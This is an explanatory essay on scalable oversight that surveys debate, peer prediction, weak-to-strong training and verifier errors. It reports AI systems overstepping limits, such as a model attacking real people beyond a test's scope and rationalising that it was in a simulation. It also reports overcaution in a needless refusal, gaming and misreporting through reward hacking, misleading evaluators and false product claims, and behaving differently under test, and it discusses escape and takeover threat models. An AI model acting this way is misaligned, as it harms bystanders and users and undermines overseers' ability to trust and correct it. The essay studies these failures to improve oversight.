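The ceiling is the score the strong model gets if it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

When a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4 to do language tasks, plain training recovered about a quarter of the performance gap between the two. When Burns and colleagues also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers where they differed from the teacher's, it recovered nearly 80%. But plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, which is the closest of these tasks to training a model on human values.

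A student can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the ability the task requires, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. As in reward modelling, random mistakes in the labels do limited damage, here because the student can't predict them. But a strong student can learn mistakes that follow a pattern. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors might be easier for later models to imitate, and that their own results might look too good because GPT-4's initial training data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks.

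More recent evidence concerns a model's conduct rather than its skill. Anthropic trained models on documents based on the constitution, then on good responses to difficult questions, then in a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. Each stage reduced misbehaviour in honeypots (staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave), even though the honeypots were unlike the training data. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training came before Anthropic published the honeypot scenario, so they couldn't have learned the right response from reading about it.

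This is evidence that good behaviour can carry over to new situations. But people could judge what the models did in every honeypot, so the results don't show what happens when a model's work becomes too complicated for anyone to judge.

Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, have disagreed about this for years, although they wrote the first paper on debate together. Irving says they sketched the disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled up would generalize to good behaviour. Irving expects some kind of sharp change between human-level and superhuman systems. All the training data comes from one side of that change, so he doesn't trust it as a guide to how a system will behave on the other.

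His example is Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they also trained it on some poetry, it still avoided racism in factual answers but would write horrible poems about racism. The training had apparently taught it to avoid racism only in a particular kind of text, while the team wanted it to avoid racism altogether.

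Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, objected that Sparrow was much weaker than today's models, and that a model capable enough to be dangerous would surely understand that a rule against racism also covers poems. Irving replied that he had recently asked Claude Fable an ordinary question about his rental contract, and it refused because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack. He accepts that better models may generalize better, but thinks developers rely too much on that generalization.

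The rental contract shows that capable models still apply rules in the wrong places, though a needless refusal is a fairly safe mistake. Reed's objection also assumes that a model that knows what a rule covers will follow it. Sparrow may not have known that the rule covered poems, but a more capable model could know what a rule covers and break it anyway.

Carlsmith considers what happens if people also misjudge the training cases. If developers reward a model for lies they can't detect, they may give it bad motives that show up elsewhere. But Carlsmith notes that it is an open question which flaws in training lead to which dangers. A model that has learned to cheat on its tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world when it gets the chance. Irving, on the other hand, sees no strong argument that a model slightly misaligned in small matters would become good once it could do something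 much worse.

### Paying reporters to agree

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose two models each read a passage of a contract and report whether it has a flaw. Each is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and half of all passages are flawed. If both report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

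If one of them lies by always reporting the opposite of what it thinks, they agree only when exactly one of them has misjudged the passage:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Rewarding each agreement therefore makes honesty the best strategy for each model as long as the other is honest. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither model gains by changing its strategy alone. The overseer doesn't have to read the contract. But both models could also say "yes" every time, in which case they would always agree and get a higher reward than they would for honesty.

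Paying for agreement also fails when flaws are rare. If only 5% of passages have a flaw, a reporter that thinks it has found one should expect the other reporter to report a flaw only 30% of the time, so it earns more by reporting no flaw. An overseer trying to find the one bad passage in a long contract would therefore be paying the reporters not to report it.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a way around the problem of rare flaws. Their scheme uses each reporter's report to forecast the other's, and pays the reporter according to how accurate that forecast is. In the example, a report of a flaw produces a forecast that the other reporter has a 30% chance of reporting one too, while a report of no flaw produces a forecast of 21%. The payment is highest, on average, when the forecast matches what the reporter expects, so a reporter that has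 seen a flaw does best to report it. To calculate the forecasts, the overseer has to know how common flaws are and how accurate the reporters are.

Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removes that requirement by asking each person in a large group for an answer and a forecast of everyone else's answers. People get a bonus for choosing an answer that is more common than the group forecast. If 30% report a flaw when the typical forecast was 20%, reporting a flaw earns the bonus.

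Under Miller and colleagues' scheme, reporters can still do best by all giving the same answer every time. In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a simple correction, which is to subtract how often the reporters agree when they are looking at different passages. Two reporters who always say "yes" also agree about unrelated passages, so they earn nothing. With half of the passages flawed, the payments look like this:

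| What both reporters do | Agreement on the same passage | Agreement on different passages | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Say "yes" if the passage is longer than average, as half are | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The last strategy defeats the scheme. A passage's length is a poor guide to whether it has a flaw, but both reporters can measure it without error, so reporting it earns a much higher reward than reporting the truth. Two human strangers would find it hard to settle on the same irrelevant feature without talking to each other, but two AI models with similar training might do it without planning to cheat, just because the same features stand out to both. Two copies of one model could agree every time even if they were usually wrong.

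Models do make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. If this continues, agreement between models will become weaker evidence that an answer is correct as models improve.

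Peer prediction has nevertheless worked in some tests. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) rewarded answers that helped predict other models' answers. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with this reward restored most of the truthfulness it had lost in earlier training. This worked even when the model that calculated the reward had only 135 million parameters. By contrast, models used as ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

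The method looks promising against one dishonest model when the other models' answers still carry information about the truth. It looks less promising when a group of models shares a blind spot, because the method doesn't penalize any of them for it. Checking whether the models' mistakes are independent requires knowing the right answers to a good sample of questions.

### Checking the model instead

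An overseer who doesn't check answers has to check whether the model has adopted the principles. Asking the model, the obvious method, is not enough, because a model that can explain a rule and correctly say whether a proposed action would break it may still break the rule when it is working.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions during a test of its hacking ability against real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. It had internet access, and the company's usual cyber safeguards were off.

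AISI then re-created the situation without internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include evidence that the person the model was targeting was real and not part of the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the situation.

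With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with 16, it went ahead every time. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked anyway in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often took the action in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question: when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

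The models often didn't mention the danger. Of the runs in which a model went ahead, between 11% and 57% included explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the person was part of the simulation. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue.

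In the follow-up experiments, a model that suspected it was in a simulation was right, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. But in the original incident the people were real, and Mythos 5 was wrong to suspect a simulation. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

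They suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without details of how Anthropic trained it. If they are right, this is a particular problem for training on written principles, because a model that ranks two responses against a constitution is answering a direct question. It could rank every pair correctly and still break one of those principles a few hours into a difficult task.

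Adding another rule may not help, because a model may not follow it. Under the revised Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when there are signs of a simulation. This rule is sensible and would have applied to much of what happened in July, but Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit instruction not to.

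An overseer could use the gap by having a separate copy of the model review serious actions before the first copy takes them. Because the second copy would be answering a direct question, it might well recognize the harm. This seems worth doing, but it reintroduces a check on the work.

Observing a model in realistic tests gives better evidence than questioning it, but the model may behave differently in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the right purpose and a wrong one moved its score substantially in opposite directions. A good score may therefore show only that the model guessed what the testers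 were looking for.

Developers therefore combine several methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Outside organizations have started to examine these methods. In November 2026 the research organization Transluce agreed to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight.

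Checking a model can take much less work than checking its answers. If it writes a million letters, the work of one thorough investigation is spread over all of them. But detecting rare failures takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks, developers would need about 30,000 test runs without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Developers would also have to repeat much of this testing for every new version.

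Some failures are too dangerous to test for. Developers can't give a model a real opportunity to seize power to see whether it would take it, because they might not get a second attempt. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He thinks it is comparatively easy to write instructions that rule out such behaviour, because sabotage or an attempted takeover would flagrantly violate almost any reasonable instructions. He finds it harder to make sure that a model follows them the first time it has a real choice.

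Carlsmith points out that people manage this kind of trust. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. Developers can run far more experiments on a model than anyone could on a friend, and he expects that to help a great deal. But as models become more capable, more situations give them dangerous options, so developers can safely experiment in fewer situations.

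## Whether a weaker judge can use the help it is given

An overseer who doesn't want to rely entirely on a model's training needs some check on the model's work. Debate and spot checks make this practical by requiring only a few small judgements. A lawyer with no time to read a 400-passage contract might only have to decide whether passages 31 and 212 conflict. But the lawyer still has to decide correctly, perhaps while two capable systems argue opposite sides. The judge could also be an AI model weaker than the systems it is judging.

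Researchers test judges on questions with known answers, usually comparing debate with two simpler arrangements. In one, the judge answers alone. In the other, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which in most experiments is wrong half the time. Known answers make the judge easy to score, but they limit the experiments to questions that somebody can already answer. Overseers most need help with questions that nobody can answer yet, and good results may not carry over to those.

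### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Debate first worked well when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people mostly from New York University's debate team argued about the plots of science-fiction stories. The judges saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy.

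The judges' mistakes suggested that debate would improve with more skilled debaters. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. After consultancies, 52% of the mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the evidence, and a more skilled adviser would be better at obscuring it. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

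Debates between language models soon did better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the text from the judge. They found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did. With stronger judges, accuracy after debates reached only 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for a judge that could read the text.

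Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested language models as judges on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy is easy to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time. Debate clearly helped more than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, and giving the judge the article worked better still. When the judge could see everything, as in the mathematics and logic questions, debate helped little or not at all. The weakest judge did worse on these questions after reading a debate than alone.

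In other cases, the stronger model chose which answer to defend, as it would in real use. When it was the only adviser, it convinced judges about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When it faced an opponent, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

### When the judge can see everything

Hiding text from a judge is a convenient way to make it weaker, but a capable system's advantage over its overseer will often be skill rather than access to a document. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a gap in skill. A strong model wrote an answer to a problem and argued for it. A second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer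 was correct. For comparison, the same judge also gave verdicts without a critic.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges using a measure called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. For wrong answers, let P be the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and R the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then

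F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for wrong answers and right answers. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that approves every answer has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

Adding the critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

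| Stronger model and judge | Problems | Change in macro-F1 | Own checking without critic | Own checking with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
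| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14, because the judge did better on its own than it had with the more complex instructions.

In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and didn't reject right answers noticeably more often.

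Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In the two pairings that didn't gain, the critic was at most 0.7 points better. Second, the judge must test what the critic says, for example by running the critic's counterexample through the program to see whether the program fails. The two judges that didn't gain tended to summarize the critic's objection as if it were a witness's testimony, and they checked less themselves than they did without a critic.

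Judging was easier than producing in all five pairings, but this was a poor guide to whether debate would help. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems by themselves but could correctly classify 76–91% of answers. This comparison slightly favors judging, because random guessing classifies half of all answers correctly but never solves a programming problem. The critic's advantage over the judge better predicted whether debate would help.

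This is a promising hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule. Both conditions went unmet in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either condition matters without the other. The three pairings that gained also involved the most capable models, so general ability might explain some of the difference.

A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. When Elasky and colleagues removed every speech after the first critique, the judges' scores hardly changed, and in the three successful pairings the judges gave the same verdict as before 94–99% of the time. When labelling answers, an overseer could therefore save money by asking for one answer, one critique and one verdict. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that three rounds of debate had no significant benefit over one.

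The judges that gained scored within 3 points of the critic, so an overseer who skipped the judge and accepted the critic's opinion would have done about as well. A judge is useful because the critic might lie, but these critics were free to argue for whatever they believed, and nobody had trained them to win by deception. Kenton and colleagues note a related problem: their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor at defending wrong answers. Most of these experiments test whether a judge can cope with debaters that were not trained to win. A few studies have trained debaters to win, which is a harder test because the debaters can learn what a particular judge gets wrong.

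### Judges who start with the wrong belief

A judge who is right after a debate may have known the answer already. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, controlled for this by asking people for an answer and a confidence rating before and after they read a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, and each participant judged only one debate. About half the participants began with a correct belief about the general topic, and the rest with a false one that could mislead them on the specific question. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably get a question about 1970s aviation policy wrong.

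Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gain from debate is encouraging, but people who abandoned their first answers and tossed a coin would also have improved, from 41% to about 50%. Debate may therefore have helped partly by making people doubt a false belief, without giving them a good reason to accept the true one.

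People's confidence helped show which verdicts to trust. When people judged a debate on the topic they were asked about, 61.3% of their verdicts were right. This rose to 75.0% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones also helped, raising accuracy from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it.

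The paper's title overstates the contrast between human and AI judges. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from training. They had less room to improve than people did, and their final scores were still far higher.

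Carro and colleagues gave the models false beliefs by telling them to adopt a mistaken view of the topic but to change their minds if the debate contained strong enough reasons. Debate improved overall accuracy, which includes models that started with true beliefs, by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made little difference to three other large models. This is weaker evidence than the human results, because a model told to play a mistaken person may keep doing so even when the debate is convincing.

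Discussion could lead AI judges away from the right answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models with different assigned backgrounds. These results give an overseer a reason to use different models and count their votes before any discussion, though Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels.

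Debate also helped on a subject where people had stronger opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Both groups judged factual claims more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate.

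### Judges who know what the model thinks

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the AI system would give if asked directly. A real overseer often does know, and also knows that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in this position. They chose questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that most participants would know little about the subject. The model was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

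In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to a model. The model's original answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, so people would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every original answer. They were right 71% of the time. On the question the model got wrong, 72 of the 192 people answered correctly. But for the overall figure to be 71%, participants must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, so participants lost more correct answers this way than they gained by catching errors.

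Even the 72 successes include some luck. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation although it had originally given the wrong one. In another 40, the participant drew out contradictions in the model's statements or worked out the answer by combining its replies. These methods are closer to what an overseer needs, but they would be less effective against a system that tells a consistent false story.

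Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it did when the model's original answer was wrong. The second result may be more important for oversight, because a judge who always agrees with the model also scores 75% and never catches an error.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer first, and half also received a list of things GPT-4 suggested looking up. The suggestions didn't help. The group that had them was right 73% of the time, and the other group was right 74% of the time.

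After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who looks up a minor claim in GPT-4's answer and finds it true may trust the conclusion more, even though the mistake is elsewhere. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered in part of the study, didn't remove the effect.

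Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to show that people do better without help, but its results cast doubt on the value of the help.

These results also cast doubt on an earlier success. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who had longer conversations about factual questions were less likely to get them right. The successful participants may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer for everything else. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, so it will work less well as models learn more.

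An overseer can avoid some of this bias by hiding the system's answer from the judge. But if the question is whether a system is safe to release, the judge can usually guess what the system would claim and what the company wants to hear. Recchia and colleagues call this implicit consultancy, because the judge's belief has the same effect as an adviser would.

### When the gap gets wider

All these experiments compare particular judges with particular systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what happens as the systems get stronger. They treated oversight as a game and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer has a score of G and the system a score of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

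P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same score as the system wins half the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each model had separate scores for playing the overseer and the system, because a model may be better at one role than the other. Engels and colleagues then worked out how both scores changed with a model's general ability, measured by its rating on the public website Chatbot Arena.

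The study used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge and has to pick the true answer. In the third game, the overseer looks for a deliberate flaw in a computer program, and in the fourth, it tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues also considered chains of oversight similar to recursive reward modelling, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. A chain succeeds only if every step does. For a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated these chances of success with the best number of steps:

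| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the gap widens in every game except debate, where they level off at about 50%. Debate looks much better than the other games mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. Debate's 51.7% is therefore hardly evidence of successful oversight.

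The debate results are more hopeful, because more capable models were better judges but no better at fooling a judge. In the coding game, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, but only because stronger attackers were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, not because they hid it better. Adding steps to the chain of oversight helps when the overseer has the advantage over a system of equal ability, but a single step works best when the system has the advantage.

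Recchia and colleagues suggest a less hopeful reason why debate judges improved. The questions stayed equally difficult, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, the trend won't help with questions the judge can't answer. The predictions come from models that researchers had only instructed to deceive in simple games, so the percentages are better for comparing games than for estimating the risk from a real system.

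### When a person carries out a check badly

Most theory about proofs treats the judge as a program that never makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* replaces it with a person who questions an AI system about a claim, checks some of the details and rejects the claim if any check fails. The model uses two error rates. The first, q, is the highest probability that a properly done check passes a false claim. The second is the probability that the person does the check wrongly, which is at most 1 − c if they do it properly with probability at least c.

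In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake. Its chance of passing one check is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

and its chance of passing n such checks is at most this number to the power n. A true claim is at risk too, because any mistake might cause the person to reject it. If the system always gives adequate answers, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least cⁿ. Extra checks therefore catch more false claims but also put more true ones at risk.

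In one worked example, a system claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, and a person wants to accept a wrong result at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time. A person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, so a wrong result could pass 6.2% of the time. A quicker test is to multiply a random column of zeros and ones by the second table and then by the first, and check that multiplying the same column by the claimed result gives the same answer. A wrong result fails this test at least half the time. If the person does each test properly about 99.2% of the time and the system answers adequately 99% of the time, then with five tests the person accepts a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time.

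Small checks aren't always better than the full multiplication. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, the person could do it reliably enough to meet both targets. The paper assumes these levels of difficulty for illustration and doesn't measure people doing the checks.

Its other main example, a conference schedule, shows how mistakes can add up. Suppose a schedule has to meet 20 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and the person makes a mistake in 2% of checks. If the schedule fails one requirement, a random check has only a 5% chance of testing that one. The person would need 60 random checks to guarantee less than a 5% chance of accepting the faulty schedule, and a correct schedule would then be guaranteed only a 30% chance of passing. If the person instead checked each of the 20 requirements once, they would miss the failure at most 2% of the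 time and accept a correct schedule at least 67% of the time. Random checks are most useful when each one has a good chance of exposing any error, as in the multiplication example.

The guarantee also assumes that the person is equally reliable whatever the system says. This seems a strong assumption, given the freelancers who became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. An overseer who measures people's error rate on neutral material may underestimate how often those people will make mistakes after a capable system has told them what to expect.

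## What happens when a system is trained against an imperfect check

The freelancers who accepted GPT-4's wrong answers were judging whatever GPT-4 happened to write. A judge's mistakes matter more in training, because a system that is rewarded for passing a check learns to produce whatever passes, including wrong answers that the judge accepts.

A check can err in two ways. It can pass a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance, or fail a right one, which is a false rejection. Reward hacking means scoring well on the check without achieving the intended aim, as the Dafny program did when it met its contract by always returning 0.

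Most recent research on training against imperfect checks uses automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with a key or running a program's tests. In the usual training method, a model answers the same question several times. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

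### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Suppose a model can answer programming questions in two ways. It can try to solve the problem, and its code then passes the tests 60% of the time and is correct whenever it passes. Or it can take a shortcut, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and its code then passes 90% of the time but is never correct. At first, the model takes the shortcut on 10% of questions.

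In a simplified picture of training, each round multiplies the share of each approach by how often it passes, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The odds of the shortcut therefore grow by half in every round:

| Round | Answers that use the shortcut | Answers that pass | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 63% | 54% |
| 5 | 46% | 74% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 86% | 8% |

The share of passing programs that are correct falls from 86% to 9% during training, even though the tests haven't changed. The developers see the pass rate climb from 63% to 86%, which looks like progress. Training would remove the shortcut if it passed only 50% of the time, and would favor neither approach if it passed exactly 60% of the time.

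Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse when this happens. Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. If the check never rejects a right answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Reward depends only on p, so training can raise p and q together. For example, if p rises from 60% to 66% while q rises from 20% to 30%, correctness falls from 48% to 46.2%. In general, correctness falls while reward rises when

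p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

Two things affect whether q grows. Wrong answers that pass the check influence training in proportion to how common they are, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. Learning to give right answers can also make these wrong answers more or less likely, depending on how the model produces each kind. In one simulation, correctness rose along with reward when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when half were wrong, it fell throughout.

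Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so a model that copied the hint would pass. The model first learned from examples, of which 30% were correct and 30% were wrong but would pass. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The researchers designed this task to make cheating easy, so the result shows how large the gap between accepted and correct answers can become, but not how often to expect one.

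Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, detect such a gap from their training records alone. The records would be identical in a world where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong, because the check gives the same verdicts in both and the model learns the same things. An alarm that uses only those records therefore can't tell the two worlds apart, and a correction that uses only them can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking right ones. As with Marklund and colleagues' bound on the information in a safe objective, the missing information has to come from another source.

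It can come from audits, which check whether particular accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues trained the model away from the wrong answers that the audits caught. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's answers to test questions were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. It probably helped that the hint offered one obvious way to cheat, since catching some copied answers also discouraged the others. Auditing a quarter of the answers may be less effective when the mistakes are more varied.

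### Learning to convince people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the same rise and fall with reward models. The researchers couldn't ask people to judge every output, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

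One way to optimize is to generate many outputs and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. For this method, the improvement in the large model's score was close to

d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized outputs and the original ones, so it grows as the developer optimizes harder. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is back to zero. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, d(α − β log d). Larger reward models, and more comparisons to train them on, allowed more improvement before the decline. A developer could stop at the peak, but finding it requires some measurements of what people really want.

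*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well real people could judge the output of models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward modelling described earlier. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge answers about a long text or solutions to programming problems. Training made the models better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers about the text. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the tests that evaluators thought of.

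*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant whose training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When a customer wanted a particular feature and the assistant had no information about whether a product had it, the assistant claimed that it did 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When the assistant's information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

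Liang and colleagues estimated what the model believed by asking it multiple-choice questions. The model hadn't become much more confused about the products, but its statements to customers depended less on what it believed. Customers can't test a product during the conversation, so a false claim can satisfy them as much as a true one. Asking customers after they had used the product would be a better but slower check.

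### Errors that average out

Not every unreliable check causes this. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse checks whose mistakes are random. They define

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

If a check accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the difference between those rates, called J, is 0.5. Right answers still get more reward on average, so in one mathematical model of training, the system eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect check, only more slowly. If J is zero, the system learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

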